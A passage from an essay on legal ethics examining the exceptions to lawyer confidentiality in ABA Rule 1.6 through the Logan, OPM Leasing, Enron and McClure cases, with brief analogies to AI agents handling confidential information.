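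Massachusetts later adopted a broader version. A lawyer there may reveal confidential information "to prevent the wrongful execution or incarceration of another". The exception applies even if the client does nothing further, and the lawyer need not show that prison will injure the prisoner. Miller suggests that the state may have been thinking of George Reissfelder, a Boston man who spent fifteen years in prison for a murder. His co-defendant had told a lawyer that Reissfelder was not involved, and the lawyer felt bound to say nothing for over a decade. Massachusetts kept the exception when it revised its rules, according to the Boston Bar Association's *The Impact of Recent Revisions of the Massachusetts Rules of Professional Conduct*.

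Alaska copied the exception but requires the wrongful imprisonment to be "reasonably certain". Neither state's exception covers an innocent person who is convicted but not sentenced to prison. In 2011, Moliterno found no reported case or ethics opinion that applied either version. It is therefore hard to say what the exceptions have achieved, though a lawyer who used one without being challenged would leave no such record.

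Two other states went further and made disclosure a duty for all lawyers, according to the ABA Journal's *Some states now require all attorneys to report wrongful convictions*. Since 2014, Arizona has required any lawyer with new, credible and material evidence of a wrongful conviction to give it to the court, the prosecutor and the defence. North Carolina followed in 2017, while Hunt was still in prison, but its rule exempts privileged evidence and evidence that would incriminate a current or former client. Cashwell's confession was privileged, so the rule would not have required its disclosure. Ellen Murphy, who teaches legal ethics in the state, questioned whether the rule covers the situations in which lawyers other than prosecutors are likely to learn of a wrongful conviction.

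The New York City Bar Association proposed a compromise in 2010 that would have let lawyers speak only after the client's death. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers had opposed a similar proposal at the ABA, arguing that such cases are extremely rare and that lawyers already resolve them by following their consciences. The New York committee replied that we hear only about the lawyers who came forward. Nobody can count those who kept quiet for fear of punishment. This seems right, so the small number of known cases is poor evidence that such cases are rare.

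### The exception for lawyers themselves

The ABA's list has no exception for an innocent prisoner, but it has one for lawyers in disputes of their own. If Wilson had accused Kunz of mishandling his defence, Kunz could have disclosed as much of the McDonald's confession as he needed to answer the accusation. A private lawyer can also use a client's confidences to collect an unpaid bill. Moliterno compares such a lawyer with the prisoner. Both would benefit from using the client's secret, and Moliterno thinks the lawyer has a much weaker moral claim to use it, but the rule allows only the lawyer to do so.

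Defenders of the exception reply that the client has brought the disclosure on himself. According to the official comment, someone who benefits from a relationship of trust should not be able to exploit it in a way that harms the person who provided the service. Without the exception, a client could refuse to pay or make a false accusation, and then rely on the lawyer's duty of silence to win the dispute.

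This is a good answer when the client starts the dispute. But the exception also applies when an outsider claims that the lawyer and client defrauded him together, even if the client has done nothing to the lawyer. The lawyer may respond before anyone has filed a case. The usual worry about candour doesn't favour the lawyers' exception either. Miller observes that lawyers defending themselves often reveal statements a client made to get legal advice, whereas Wilson was boasting about the McDonald's murder, not asking for advice.

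### Should lawyers fill the gaps themselves?

Any written list of exceptions, for lawyers or AI assistants, will leave out some serious harms. The legal scholar William Simon argues that lawyers should judge each case on its merits instead of following categorical rules. On his view, Kunz may have been wrong to stay silent even though no exception allowed him to speak.

Bruce Green, a law professor at Fordham University, made a narrower argument in an affidavit supporting Hughes. He wrote that the professional rules are "rules of reason", and that lawyers may have discretion to speak without an explicit exception when values as important as those behind the existing exceptions are at stake. He thought they should consider whether the confession is credible, whether disclosure is likely to work, how severe the innocent person's punishment is, and what the client wanted. His approach stays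 closer to the list than Simon's, because the lawyer has to reason from harms the list already recognises.

Both sides can find support in the preamble to the Massachusetts rules (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 2022). It calls them "rules of reason" and adds that "no worthwhile human activity can be completely defined by legal rules". But it gives lawyers discretion mainly under rules that use the word "may", and the basic duty of confidentiality uses "shall not". It also repeats the familiar argument for secrecy, that people are more likely to seek legal advice "when they know their communications will be private". A comment in the Kansas version of Rule 1.6 adds that exceptions make lawyers lose the chance to talk clients out of doing harm.

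That last argument does not fit Logan's case, since nobody could talk Wilson out of a murder he had already committed. The more general argument fits better, because Wilson could have denied everything if he had known that his lawyers might repeat his answer. There would then have been no affidavit, and Logan might have died in prison. But Moliterno notes that lawyers do not routinely warn clients about the existing exceptions. There is also no sign that Wilson had studied the rules before he answered. Still, Kunz and Coventry got the truth by asking a direct question, and a lawyer who meant to act on the answer would have owed Wilson some warning first.

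Letting the lawyers decide on the merits might not have freed Logan either. The evidence of his innocence was about as strong as a lawyer could hope for, with a confession, Hope's statement and the shotgun all supporting it. But disclosure risked Wilson's execution, and a lawyer who thought the death penalty was wrong might have refused to risk even a guilty client's life. Kunz said that he could have argued both sides "for hours". He and Coventry did use their own judgement when they resolved to break their silence if Logan faced execution, but this still left Logan in prison for life. Simon's supporters could fairly answer that years of training in strict secrecy had shaped that judgement.

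The categorical rule was also less predictable than its defenders suggest. Wilson's secret was kept only because two jurors at Logan's trial voted against death. In Virginia, a lawyer named Leslie Smith asked the state bar whether he could reveal that prosecutors had coached his client's testimony against a co-defendant, Daryl Atkins, who was facing a death sentence. The bar said no, and Smith asked again about ten years later, when his client's case was over. Moliterno recounts that a lawyer at the bar would not answer in writing but told Smith by phone that he could come forward. A judge then reduced Atkins's death sentence to life, though disciplinary panels later dismissed the charges against the prosecutors.

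Adding wrongful imprisonment to the list seems better than leaving it out or asking each lawyer to decide alone whether to make an exception. Clients could learn of the exception in advance, and a lawyer who used it would not have to rely on a lenient disciplinary board. Unlike a harm that nobody thought of, wrongful imprisonment was in the 1979 draft, and the drafters discussed it and left it out of the final list. A lawyer who invents an exception for it is therefore overruling their decision, however bad that decision was.

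But the Massachusetts exception permits disclosure without requiring it, and Kunz might well have stayed silent to protect Wilson from execution. At meetings where Moliterno presented his proposal, participants often suggested giving the client immunity from prosecution based on what the lawyer revealed. Immunity would have removed Kunz's main reason for silence. The state would have had to give up punishing Wickliffe's killer, but it was already not punishing him for that murder.

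## Fraud through the lawyer's own work: OPM Leasing, Enron and the crime-fraud exceptions

The two fraud exceptions in Rule 1.6(b) are for lawyers whose own work has helped a client cheat someone, unlike Andrew Wilson's lawyers, who had no part in the murder for which Alton Logan went to prison. A standard example is O.P.M. Leasing Services (OPM), a New York company that leased out computers. Its law firm kept closing loans for months after learning that OPM had obtained earlier ones by fraud.

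### The confession at OPM

Mordecai Weissman founded OPM in 1970, and his brother-in-law Myron Goodman soon joined him. The company borrowed money to buy computers, leased them to large businesses such as AT&T and General Motors, and used the leases as security for more loans. Customers heard that the initials stood for "other people's machines", but according to Quimbee's *In re O.P.M. Leasing Services, Inc* they stood for "other people's money".

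*The Client-Fraud Dilemma* (Krach, 1987) draws largely on the report of the trustee who investigated OPM after its bankruptcy. OPM offered such generous terms that it never made a profit. It pledged the same computers for several loans and paid bribes to get business. As its finances worsened in 1979, it began forging signatures and inflating the value of leases with Rockwell International, a large manufacturer. Goodman chose Rockwell partly because its internal procedures made the fraud unlikely to be discovered.

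The law firm Singer Hutner Levine & Seeman had represented OPM since 1971. OPM supplied more than 60% of the firm's revenue and paid it about $7.9 million in fees in total. One of the firm's lawyers, Andrew Reinhard, sat on OPM's board, and the trustee believed he was at least a reluctant but knowing participant in the fraud. The firm also wrote opinion letters assuring lenders that OPM's transactions were legally sound. By early 1979 the firm knew that Goodman had run a $5 million fraud with bad cheques.

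On 12 June 1980 Goodman told the firm that he might have carried out "wrongful transactions" for OPM. He would not give details unless the firm promised him complete confidentiality. It refused because it also represented Weissman and the company. That same day Clifton, OPM's chief in-house accountant, had sent the firm a letter revealing the lease fraud, but Goodman got hold of it before anyone there had read it. The lawyers said he grabbed it from Reinhard's hand or desk. Goodman said that he and Reinhard had made this story up.

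The firm then met Clifton and his lawyer. Clifton reported a fraud of many millions of dollars and said the firm's opinion letters had relied on false documents. He added that OPM probably could not stay in business without more fraud.

Singer Hutner hired two ethics experts, Joseph McLaughlin, a dean at Fordham Law School, and Henry Putzel, who had taught legal ethics there. They advised that the firm could keep working for OPM if Goodman assured the firm that the wrongdoing had stopped. They also said the firm had neither a duty nor a right to reveal the earlier fraud, which was already complete, and that it should require OPM to certify in writing that each new deal was legitimate.

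The firm followed this advice all summer. Its lawyers twice noticed something odd in the title documents for the Rockwell computers, but they did not check with anyone outside OPM. In September Goodman admitted a multimillion-dollar fraud and said it had ended before June. The firm voted to resign. On the experts' advice, it told anyone who asked that it and OPM had agreed to part, and Putzel told one partner that he could not warn even a close friend about OPM. OPM hired a new law firm, which unwittingly closed six more fraudulent loans.

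Krach puts OPM's total borrowing on fraudulent leases at more than $196 million. OPM borrowed about $70 million of this after the June confession and more than $15 million after the resignation. Whether or not the $70 million includes the $15 million, lenders handed over more than a third of the money after OPM's lawyers had learned of the fraud.

OPM filed for bankruptcy in March 1981. Taylor's *Ethics and The Law*, in the New York Times Magazine, reported that Goodman and Weissman pleaded guilty to defrauding lenders of more than $210 million, and that a judge sentenced Goodman to twelve years in prison and Weissman to ten. Lenders sued Singer Hutner. The trustee accepted that McLaughlin and Putzel had acted in good faith but called their advice "the worst possible" for OPM, its lenders and its next law firm. Putzel said the advice had been correct given what they knew at the time.

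Their advice depended on the difference between past fraud, which the firm had to keep secret, and future fraud, which it must not assist. But the firm relied on Goodman's word to tell which kind it was dealing with. According to Taylor, he had been promising the firm for years, sometimes in tears, that his wrongdoing was behind him. The written certificates did not help either, since they came from the company whose honesty was in doubt.

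### The 1983 vote and the noisy withdrawal

The ABA was drafting its Model Rules while the OPM case went through the courts. The 1982 draft of Rule 1.6 had two provisions on fraud. One let a lawyer reveal confidences to prevent "substantial injury to the financial interests or property of another", whether or not the lawyer's services had been used. The other let a lawyer reveal them to "rectify the consequences" of a client's crime or fraud, but only if the client had used the lawyer's services to further it.

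According to the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, the House of Delegates had time only for the rule on fees at its 1982 annual meeting and put off the rest until a meeting in New Orleans. There, on 7 February 1983, the delegates struck out the fraud provisions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lawyer ethics code set back* called the result "stunning". Taylor's long article on OPM had appeared four weeks before the vote.

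The American College of Trial Lawyers, an association of courtroom lawyers, led the opposition. One of its members, Silverman (1984), celebrated the "dramatic floor fight" in *Attorney-Client Privilege* and warned that the battle had moved to the states. The college's president, John Elam, made the usual argument about candour. He said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Legal ethics code* that once clients learn their confidences may not be safe, "lawyers will have few truths to deal with."

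OPM gives this argument some support, because Goodman stopped talking when the firm refused him complete confidentiality. But the firm refused because of its duties to Weissman and the company, not because any exception allowed it to warn the lenders. It still kept his secret from the lenders, and he borrowed another $70 million. A lawyer is unlikely to talk a client out of fraud if the client knows that the lawyer will keep working whatever happens.

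Many lawyers disliked the February result, and when the House formally adopted the Model Rules that August, it accepted a compromise in the comments. The main text still barred a lawyer from revealing a client's fraud, but the comment allowed a lawyer who had resigned to give notice of the resignation, or to "withdraw or disaffirm any opinion, document, affirmation, or the like". This wording made the noisy withdrawal possible. Pope's *Rule 1.6 and the noisy withdrawal* describes it as a loophole created by political compromise.

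Singer Hutner could have made a noisy withdrawal in September 1980 by writing to the lenders that they should no longer rely on its opinion letters. Any lender would have suspected a problem, and a new law firm that heard of the letter would have asked questions. But this compromise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the rule, because lawyers normally may not hint at a secret, and a noisy withdrawal is useful only if the outsider takes the hint. It is also a crude warning, because a lender who hears only that a lawyer has disowned a letter cannot tell which leases are false, or whether the problem is a forgery or a dispute over fees.

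Pope found that the overwhelming majority of states that adopted the Model Rules had added a provision for preventing fraud, one for rectifying it, or both. Maryland adopted a rule substantially the same as the rejected 1982 draft, effective January 1987. The ABA's delegates nevertheless turned down another fraud exception in 1991. In August 2001 they considered separate proposals for preventing a fraud and for repairing its damage. *A Changing Role for Lawyers in a Post-Enron World?* reports that the proposals were "badly defeated" and that one was withdrawn.

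### Enron, section 307 and the 2003 vote

Enron, a Texas energy company that had hidden its losses in a network of partnerships, went bankrupt that December. Two months later, Koniak (2002) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Prof. Susan P. Koniak* that nobody should be surprised to find lawyers near the fraud. She listed OPM among earlier cases in which respected firms had helped dishonest clients. She argued that accountants alone could not have kept Enron going, because a large company cannot deceive investors for long without lawyers.

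One of Enron's deals shows what she meant. In December 1999 the company was short of its profit target, so it "sold" some barges to the investment bank Merrill Lynch for $7 million. Cramton's *The Lawyer's Role in Preventing Corporate Fraud* describes a secret oral promise to buy them back within six months at a price that gave Merrill the equivalent of interest. This made the deal a loan in substance, but Enron reported a profit on a sale. Cramton points out that prestigious law firms gave opinions calling it a sale and that the deal could not have gone through without the lawyers.

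Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, signed on 30 July 2002. Section 307 told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and bonds, to set standards for lawyers who practise before it. As the SEC quotes the Act, a lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation of securities law must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If they do not respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the board of directors or one of its independent committees. Lawyers call this reporting up, and it breaks no confidence because the client is the company, not the executive who hired the lawyer.

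The resulting rules, which the SEC (2012) published as Part 205 on 6 February 2003, also permit reporting out. A lawyer may give the SEC confidential information without the company's consent to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, to stop the company from committing perjury or a similar deception in an SEC proceeding, or to rectify the damage from a violation that the company used the lawyer's services to further.

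In November 2002, the SEC had also proposed requiring lawyers to resign and notify the SEC when a company ignored their warnings, a step known as noisy withdrawal. The SEC's *Final Rule* left out this requirement but kept the proposal open for further comment. The ABA therefore had reason to fear that the government would write the profession's rules if the ABA did nothing. Some delegates said this was why the House changed its mind, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Attorneys face new rules on secrets*.

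In March 2002 the ABA had set up a task force on corporate responsibility, and the task force recommended the fraud exceptions that the delegates had turned down in the summer of 2001. The Conference of Chief Justices, whose members head the courts that adopt or reject the ABA's rules, passed a resolution in support.

The House approved exceptions (b)(2) and (b)(3) in San Francisco on 11 August 2003, by 218 votes to 201, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bar Assn. Approves Ethics Rule Changes*. The ABA was mostly catching up with the states, since Cramton counted 41 that already let lawyers disclose a client's criminal fraud to prevent it. In the Los Angeles Times' *ABA Code Targets Corporate Crimes*, Stephen Gillers, who teaches legal ethics at New York University, called the result a "tectonic shift" towards considering the victims, but the practical change was smaller.

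Even some of the people involved misdescribed the change. Little, a delegate, told Colorado lawyers in *Changes to Model Rules and New Corporate Governance Resolution* that the new rule "requires" them to reveal a client's planned fraud, when it only permits them to.

### What a lawyer must establish

Exception (b)(2) lets a lawyer prevent a client's fraud, and (b)(3) lets a lawyer deal with the damage from one. They share four conditions.

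The two crime-fraud exceptions apply only if the client commits the crime or fraud, unlike the exception for death and bodily harm. Koniak defines fraud for her students as "lying to someone to get them to give you their stuff". A client who breaks a contract or honestly overvalues a building may cost a lender just as much as a fraud would, but neither exception lets the lawyer warn the lender.

The injury to someone else's finances or property must be substantial, but the rule sets no minimum sum. A $20,000 loss might ruin a retired couple but barely affect a bank, and the rule does not specify whose financial position counts. The victim must also be someone other than the client, so a company looted by its own executives does not qualify if it is the lawyer's client. The lawyer then has to turn to Rule 1.13, which covers lawyers for organisations. The ABA amended that rule at the same 2003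 meeting to clarify the duty to report up within the organisation.

The official comment defines **reasonable certainty** only for bodily harm, not for financial loss. A fraud in progress will usually qualify, because the victim is certain to lose something if the client succeeds. The standard is harder to apply when a client promises to stop. In June 1980 Singer Hutner had to weigh Goodman's assurance against his record and Clifton's warning that OPM could not survive honestly. The trustee thought the firm was plainly wrong to believe Goodman.

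These exceptions apply only if the client used the lawyer's work to further the fraud, but the lawyer need not have known at the time. An opinion letter written in good faith but based on forged leases is enough. The client can also have used the lawyer's services without the lawyer's name appearing on the work. Koniak describes a lawyer who drafted misleading statements for investors and left his own and his firm's names off them, apparently to avoid being sued.

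A lawyer who avoids learning the facts will never have the knowledge needed to use either exception. Koniak doubted that Enron's lawyers "knew" of any fraud, in the sense of believing it was fraud, because they had persuaded themselves that the company was just inside the law. In 2023 the ABA's delegates voted 216 to 102 to address part of this problem by amending the rule on accepting and dropping clients. Compliance Week's *ABA resolution latest effort to separate lawyers from clients' crimes* quotes the new duty to "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances" of each representation. That duty would have required Singer Hutner to look into the odd title documents.

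### A $5 million loan

Suppose a leasing company borrows $5 million from a bank. Its lawyer writes in an opinion letter that the leases securing the loan are valid. The bank pays $3 million in March and will pay the other $2 million on 1 June. In April the lawyer discovers that the leases are forgeries, and the company refuses to tell the bank.

The company is about to obtain the $2 million by fraud, so (b)(2) allows the lawyer to warn the bank in time to stop the payment. If the warning works, the bank's possible loss falls from $5 million to $3 million.

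The first $3 million falls under (b)(3), which allows disclosure to "prevent, mitigate, or rectify" the injury. The company still has $1.3 million of that money in an account and plans to move it abroad on Friday. It has spent $600,000 on a warehouse and $1.1 million on wages and old debts. If the lawyer speaks before Friday, the bank can ask a court to freeze the account, which would mitigate the loss by $1.3 million. A claim on the warehouse could rectify another $600,000. The bank would then lose $1.1 million instead of $5 million.

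Both exceptions use the word "prevent", but (b)(2) is about preventing the client's fraud and (b)(3) is about preventing the injury it causes. Suppose the bank, still unaware of the forgeries, is about to sell a $1 million share of the loan to a pension fund. The company has nothing more to do, so there is no future fraud by the client to prevent under (b)(2). But the fraud the company has already committed will injure the fund, and (b)(3) lets the lawyer make a disclosure to prevent that injury. The disclosure would not change the total loss, but it would keep the fund from bearing part of it.

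If the lawyer finds the forgeries only in July, after the bank has paid everything, (b)(2) no longer applies, but (b)(3) permits disclosure to help the bank recover what it still can. If nothing is recoverable, disclosure cannot repair the loss, and the lawyer may not reveal the forgeries merely to get the client punished.

The exceptions can also call for different amounts of disclosure. Disowning the opinion letter should be enough to stop the June payment, since a sensible bank would not pay out on security that the borrower's lawyer has just disowned. But disowning the letter would not tell the bank about the account or about Friday, and the lawyer would probably have to reveal both to save the $1.3 million.

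Under these terms, Singer Hutner could have warned OPM's existing lenders in June 1980 without deciding whether to believe Goodman. The old loans were frauds that had used the firm's letters, so (b)(3) would have applied even if he had stopped committing fraud. This would have avoided the main flaw in McLaughlin and Putzel's advice. In September, the firm could also have warned OPM's new lawyers if this was necessary to protect the next lenders.

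But a firm that gets 60% of its income from one client has a strong reason not to disclose that client's fraud when the rules permit it. Cramton found it "virtually unheard of" for a lawyer to blow the whistle on a client, even where the law required it. The predicted damage to candour therefore looks exaggerated, because clients have little to fear from an exception that lawyers hardly ever use. For the same reason, the 2003 vote probably protected few lenders. The exceptions may do more good as a threat, because a lawyer who is free to tell the bank can press the client harder to confess.

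### Why the lawyer's own work must be involved

In the loan example, suppose the company's owner is also getting divorced, and in April his divorce lawyer finds the forged leases among his papers. The lawyer must keep this confidential while the bank pays out another $2 million, because the owner did not use the divorce to further the fraud. If the papers showed that he was about to poison someone, the lawyer could disclose it.

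Part of the explanation is that a life matters more than money. Krach observes that almost nobody disputes that a lawyer may speak to prevent an imminent death, whereas people disagree sharply about speaking to protect property. A threat to life is reason enough to speak, but a financial loss needs a further reason, and the client's misuse of the lawyer provides one. A client who uses legal advice to commit fraud has a weak claim to the confidentiality that comes with it. Courts reason the same way about attorney-client privilege, which does not protect communications made to further a crime or fraud. Hogan Lovells' *Finger a Dishonest Client?* (2006) draws this connection in explaining why Washington, D.C., adopted both exceptions.

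The lawyer's responsibility also differs. The bank lent the money partly because it trusted the opinion letter, so a lawyer who stays silent after discovering the forgeries leaves a false assurance uncorrected. The divorce lawyer never assured the bank of anything. Krach mentions that at least one Singer Hutner partner felt deep guilt when Putzel told the firm it could not warn other lawyers away from OPM.

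The condition also protects people who need advice about wrongdoing. A suspect who hires a lawyer after a fraud has not used that lawyer's services to commit it, so the lawyer must still keep the suspect's secrets. Krach gives a more sympathetic example, a grocer in a poor area who can stay solvent only by breaking a badly drafted food stamp regulation and needs to be able to ask a lawyer about it. Financial harm is much more common than deadly harm, and an exception for all of it would apply to ordinary work on taxes, debts and divorces.

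The objection is that none of this matters to the victim. The bank loses the same $2 million whichever lawyer finds the forgeries, and it can hardly have agreed to bear the loss if the finder is the borrower's divorce lawyer, who didn't write the opinion letter. The condition also lets lawyers speak in the cases where they are most likely to be sued, as Singer Hutner was, so a critic could fairly suspect that the exceptions protect lawyers at least as much as lenders.

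This objection is stronger against (b)(2) than against (b)(3). Someone who has already committed a fraud has a legitimate need for confidential advice, and if (b)(3) did not require that the client used the lawyer's services in the fraud, it would let defence lawyers report their own clients. Someone about to commit a fraud has no comparable need for a lawyer's silence. The ABA's 1982 draft and the SEC's Part 205 both apply the services requirement only to disclosures meant to repair damage, not to those meant to prevent it. Some states' fraud exceptions are also wider than the ABA's.

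For preventing fraud, the condition in (b)(2) seems to leave too many victims without a warning. Its best defence is that a lawyer who worked on the loan has seen the documents and knows what the bank was told, while a divorce lawyer who finds a suspicious lease may be misreading a deal that somebody else negotiated. But the words "reasonably certain" already exclude a lawyer who is guessing. The condition would also restrict some agents much less than others. An AI system that handled all of the leasing company's paperwork would have worked on nearly every fraud it found, so the condition would seldom require it to stay silent.

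## Asking another lawyer first: McClure v. Thompson and the exception for legal advice

Before OPM's law firm decided what to do about Goodman, it asked two outside experts. The fourth exception in Rule 1.6(b), which the ABA added in 2002, now expressly permits this by letting a lawyer reveal client information "to secure legal advice about the lawyer's compliance with these Rules". The exception did not exist in 1984, when Christopher Mecca, an Oregon defence lawyer, had to decide whether to tell the authorities where two missing children were. Mecca consulted other lawyers but never asked his client whether the children were alive.

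### Three days in Grants Pass

In April 1984 someone beat Carol Jones to death in her home in Grants Pass, Oregon. Two of her children, Michael, 14, and Tanya, 10, were missing. Investigators found fingerprints of Jones's friend Robert McClure in the blood, and the police arrested him on Saturday 28 April. His mother called the lawyer Christopher Mecca the same day. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Oregon, described what happened next in *McClure v. Thompson* (2003). It relied mainly on Mecca's notes and testimony, much of which McClure disputed.

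On Sunday night McClure's sister phoned Mecca. She was sure her brother had killed Jones, but she thought the children might still be alive, "tied up or bound someplace". Mecca brought her and her mother to the jail to confront McClure, who denied everything. By Monday McClure was less firm and talked about his drug use and his sexual fantasies about young girls. Mecca concluded that he was guilty, and that day he asked other lawyers for advice about his dilemma. In the evening McClure described two remote places, more than sixty miles apart, and offered to draw a map. Mecca wrote afterwards that he had felt the children were dead but wasn't sure.

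On Tuesday morning McClure told Mecca that "Satan killed Carol" but "Jesus saved the kids". Mecca took this to mean the children were alive. He consulted a lawyer again, then met the undersheriff and the prosecutor at noon. He hinted that he had useful information and tried to negotiate a plea deal, but the prosecutor refused. A law enforcement official later testified that the state bar and the attorney general had advised against disclosure, and that Mecca wanted to go ahead "even though there might be sanctions".

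Mecca went back to the jail and told McClure that if there was any chance the children were alive, they had to reveal the location to keep an assault from becoming a murder. McClure did not tell him they were dead. Mecca's secretary then phoned the sheriff's department anonymously with directions. Over the next day deputies found both children, each killed by a single shot to the head. Mecca withdrew from the case. The prosecution made extensive use of what the deputies found, and a jury convicted McClure of all three murders.

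### Whether Mecca had found out enough

McClure argued that Mecca's disclosure had violated his constitutional right to an effective lawyer. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument two to one in April 2003. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, in *McClure v. Belleque, Superintendent, Oregon State Penitentiary* (2003).

Judge William Fletcher, writing for the majority, first considered whether McClure had consented. Mecca's notes recorded that he had. Fifteen years later, Mecca said he had inferred consent from McClure's phone calls and the map, and he later added that McClure had nodded and said "okay". Fletcher doubted this evidence but deferred to the lower courts, which had believed Mecca. He still concluded that the consent did not excuse the disclosure, because a client must understand the risk he is agreeing to, and Mecca had never warned McClure that finding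 the children could strengthen the case against him.

The remaining exception, for death and bodily harm, required a future criminal act by the client under its 1983 wording. McClure was not going to do anything more. But if the children were alive in the woods, leaving them there would turn a kidnapping into a murder, and Fletcher held that this satisfied the requirement.

He then had to decide how much a lawyer must find out before relying on the exception, a question on which he found "remarkably little case law". McClure's new lawyers proposed requiring a "firm factual basis", a test that courts use when a lawyer suspects that a client will lie under oath. Fletcher rejected it because the rule depends only on what the lawyer "reasonably believes". He said a court should ask whether the belief was reasonable in the circumstances and whether the lawyer inquired reasonably before forming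 it. The lower federal court had found that only McClure knew the truth, that he had deliberately withheld it, and that Mecca had investigated as well as he could. Fletcher accepted those findings and ruled for the state, but he called it "a close case" and said the judges might have decided it differently if they had heard it first.

Judge Ferguson, dissenting, thought Mecca had hardly investigated. Mecca met McClure seven times in three days and never asked whether he had killed the children. Asking would not have hurt McClure, since privilege would have protected his answer. Mecca could also have driven to the places on the map, an option the two men had discussed. If he had found bodies there, he could have kept the secret, as the lawyer in *Belge* did. Ferguson also pointed out that someone who truly believed two children were dying in the woods would not have stopped to bargain with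 a prosecutor first. Mecca took McClure's silence at their last meeting to mean the children might be alive, but it suggested they were dead, because Mecca had just told him that they must disclose the location if the children might be alive.

Ferguson wanted to apply the "firm factual basis" test. He argued that if a lawyer needs firm evidence before reporting that a client will commit perjury, the lawyer needs at least as much before giving the police evidence of a murder. But the higher stakes are also a reason to act on less evidence. A lawyer who waits for firm evidence that kidnapped children are alive may let them die, which is worse than letting a lie into court. The majority's test seems better for emergencies.

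Even so, it is hard to see how Mecca's inquiry passed the majority's test. He testified that he thought it was possible, though not a strong possibility, that the children were alive, partly because his client "had not indicated anything differently". He explained that he generally took a low-key approach to questioning clients. A less flattering explanation is that he could speak only as long as he did not know that the children were dead, and a direct answer might have taken away that only ground for disclosure. Enron's lawyers also had a reason not to ask, because they could stay silent as long as they did not know about the fraud.

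### Why asking for advice needed an exception

When Mecca spoke to his fellow lawyers, the Model Rules had no exception for seeking advice. A lawyer who wanted to discuss a client's affairs with someone outside the firm had to rely on implied authority, the exception for disclosures that are a normal part of the work. In August 1998 the ABA's ethics committee concluded in Formal Opinion 98-411 that this authority usually allows a lawyer to consult an outside colleague without asking the client, if the colleague's expertise will help the client's case.

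*Can We Talk?* (Moss and Bridge, 1999), a close and rather sceptical analysis of the opinion, sets out the limits of the implied authority. The lawyer needs the client's consent to reveal privileged information, anything the client would not want disclosed, or non-public facts that could harm or embarrass the client. McClure's map fell into all three categories.

The opinion also largely left out consultations for the lawyer's own benefit. Moss and Bridge give the example of a lawyer who is not getting along with a client and asks an ethics expert whether she may drop him. They thought it "hardly plausible" that the client had impliedly authorised that conversation. It is even less plausible that McClure had authorised Mecca to discuss whether to lead the sheriff to the children.

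Without an exception, a lawyer could be forbidden to ask for help when the client's interests conflict with the lawyer's other duties. Exception (b)(4) removes this problem. The official comment, which the North Carolina State Bar reproduces with its own version of the rule, says that implied authority will cover most requests for advice. Where it does not, the exception permits the disclosure "because of the importance of a lawyer's compliance" with the rules.

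States have accepted this exception more readily than some of the others. Kansas Courts' *Rule 240 1.6* lists only five exceptions and includes this one, although the rule would not let a lawyer warn someone like David Spaulding. Some jurisdictions go further than the ABA. *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 1.6* separately lets lawyers seek guidance from bar counsel, and the D.C. Bar rule covers advice on complying with "law, including these Rules". That wider wording would have helped the lawyer in *Belge*, whose main legal danger came from a public health statute.

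### How lawyers ask, and who must keep the secret

The simplest way to consult another lawyer is to ask a hypothetical question without names, which works for many problems with fees or conflicts of interest. It would not have worked for Mecca. The disappearance had caused what he called public "hysteria", and any lawyer in the area who heard about a murder suspect and two missing children would have known he meant McClure. A lawyer in that position needs (b)(4), because the facts the other lawyer needs in order to give advice also identify the client.

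A lawyer can use the exception whenever he needs advice about the rules, even if there is no likely death, fraud or other harm. He can therefore ask early, while the facts are still unclear. The threshold can be this low because the information goes to an adviser and not to the police, a victim or a court. If Mecca had told an ethics lawyer about the map, and that lawyer had kept quiet, McClure would have been no worse off even though the children were dead. Mecca told the sheriff's department instead, and his mistake led the prosecution to the two bodies.

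But under Opinion 98-411, a lawyer who is consulted informally owes the other lawyer's client confidentiality only after promising it, expressly or by implication. Moss and Bridge recount the opinion's example, which they call "stark, even shocking". One lawyer asks another a hypothetical tax question without obtaining a promise of confidentiality. The second lawyer later takes on a divorce and realises that the new client's spouse was the person in the tax question. The second lawyer may use the information against that spouse.

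The committee therefore advised lawyers to first get the adviser's promise to keep the consultation confidential and not to act against the client, and to avoid asking anyone who might represent the other side. Formally hiring the adviser is safer still, because the lawyer then becomes the adviser's client and the adviser owes the ordinary duty of confidentiality. An email list offers no such protection, and McGuireWoods reports that the ABA committee decided in May 2024 that the implied authority to consult a known colleague does not extend to posting a question to a wider group of lawyers.

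This exception, too, lets a lawyer reveal only what is necessary. An adviser would have needed to know that McClure had indicated where the children were and that nobody knew whether they were alive, but would not have needed the map or an account of McClure's fantasies.

Consulting even a careful adviser carries a risk, because under today's rules the adviser's own duty of confidentiality has an exception for preventing death. An adviser who was convinced that the children were alive could apparently warn the sheriff even if Mecca decided not to. This seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of letting lawyers get help. But the arrangement depends on having someone suitable to ask, and an AI agent won't have anyone unless the people who deploy it provide a channel for this.

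### What an adviser cannot settle

Another Oregon lawyer, Lynne Dickison, later handled a similar problem much more carefully. Her client, Daniel Jenkins, was in custody on a charge of soliciting murder. He told Dr. Colby, who was testing him, that he would harm a man named Bidwell and Bidwell's wife and children. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Jenkins v. Reyes* (2024), Dickison had a law student research the ethics code, spoke to her boss, called the Oregon State Bar and asked the trial judge about the problem as a hypothetical. Then she disclosed the threats. The bar later found no credible evidence of misconduct. The Ninth Circuit applied the test from McClure's case and called her inquiry "thorough and thoughtful".

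Her question to the judge is the only doubtful step. The judge presumably knew whom she represented, so phrasing it as a hypothetical can't have hidden much, and a judge presiding over a client's case is not a confidential adviser.

The bar told Dickison that she could disclose the threats as long as she "believed that they were viable". This was sound advice about the rule, but it left her to decide whether Jenkins meant what he had said. She relied on the police reports, Jenkins's violent history and Colby's opinion that Jenkins would act as soon as he could. Jenkins was not about to be released, but she feared that he would pay somebody outside to carry out the threats, the kind of crime he was already accused of. None of the four people or offices she consulted about the rules could have supplied that evidence. McLaughlin and Putzel's advice to OPM's lawyers had the same weakness.

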